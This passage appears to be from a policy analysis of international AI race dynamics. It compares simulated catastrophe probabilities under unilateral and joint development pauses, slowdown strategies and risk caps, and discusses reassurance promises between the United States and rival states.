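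In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent, so the follower's cooperation adds little in the first year. But cooperation allows the pause to continue, and after 24 months the chance falls to about 7 percent.

These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the follower instead finishes its own AI with weaker safety work, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's 12-month pause is 94 percent. Pausing alone then has almost no benefit, since the chance would be 99 percent if both countries raced at full speed.

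Patell and Guest discuss another one-sided restraint, an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival with AI. They argue that the promise would serve American interests, because a government that expects an opponent to become overwhelmingly powerful may attack first. Such a government is difficult to reassure, because a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking the promise today might look trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger.

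Patell and Guest think rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, or whether the United States will achieve it. A rival may then need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse choice, and only until it catches up. Their paper does not cover halts on development. A halt would address the same fear more directly by delaying the dangerous capability, but the reassurance would end when development resumed.

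### When the follower overtakes

A leader that stops alone loses its lead, after 12.0 months in Gan's main example. It could avoid this by slowing down instead, as long as it advanced at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. Devoting about 0.85 percent of its computing power to improving AI would be enough. But the lead would shrink to almost nothing, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 72 percent, mostly because of the follower's less careful development. Devoting 2.5 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent.

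How a leader slows down also matters. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential disaster per month for each company. It wants most of the delay to come late, when AI is most dangerous but also most useful for safety research. Gan finds that a monthly risk cap raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing, because the late slowdown lets the follower catch up when both countries' AI is most dangerous. Gan's cap is fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its cap if China sped up. Without that adjustment, the cap could increase global risk even while reducing the risk from American companies.

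Some people think a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power. A government that agreed would be unlikely to pause for the full 12 months, because by the end it would have no time left to respond to a surprise.

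The leading country might first try to lengthen its lead. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the longest safe pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it only to 13.4 months. Better protection of American models and algorithms could therefore prolong a pause more than further limits on chips. But Plan A requires countries to publish their AI research so that they can monitor each other. The AI Futures Project accepts that such openness suits an international agreement better than a pause by one country, so a government that had guarded its secrets while pausing alone would have to start sharing them to join Plan A.
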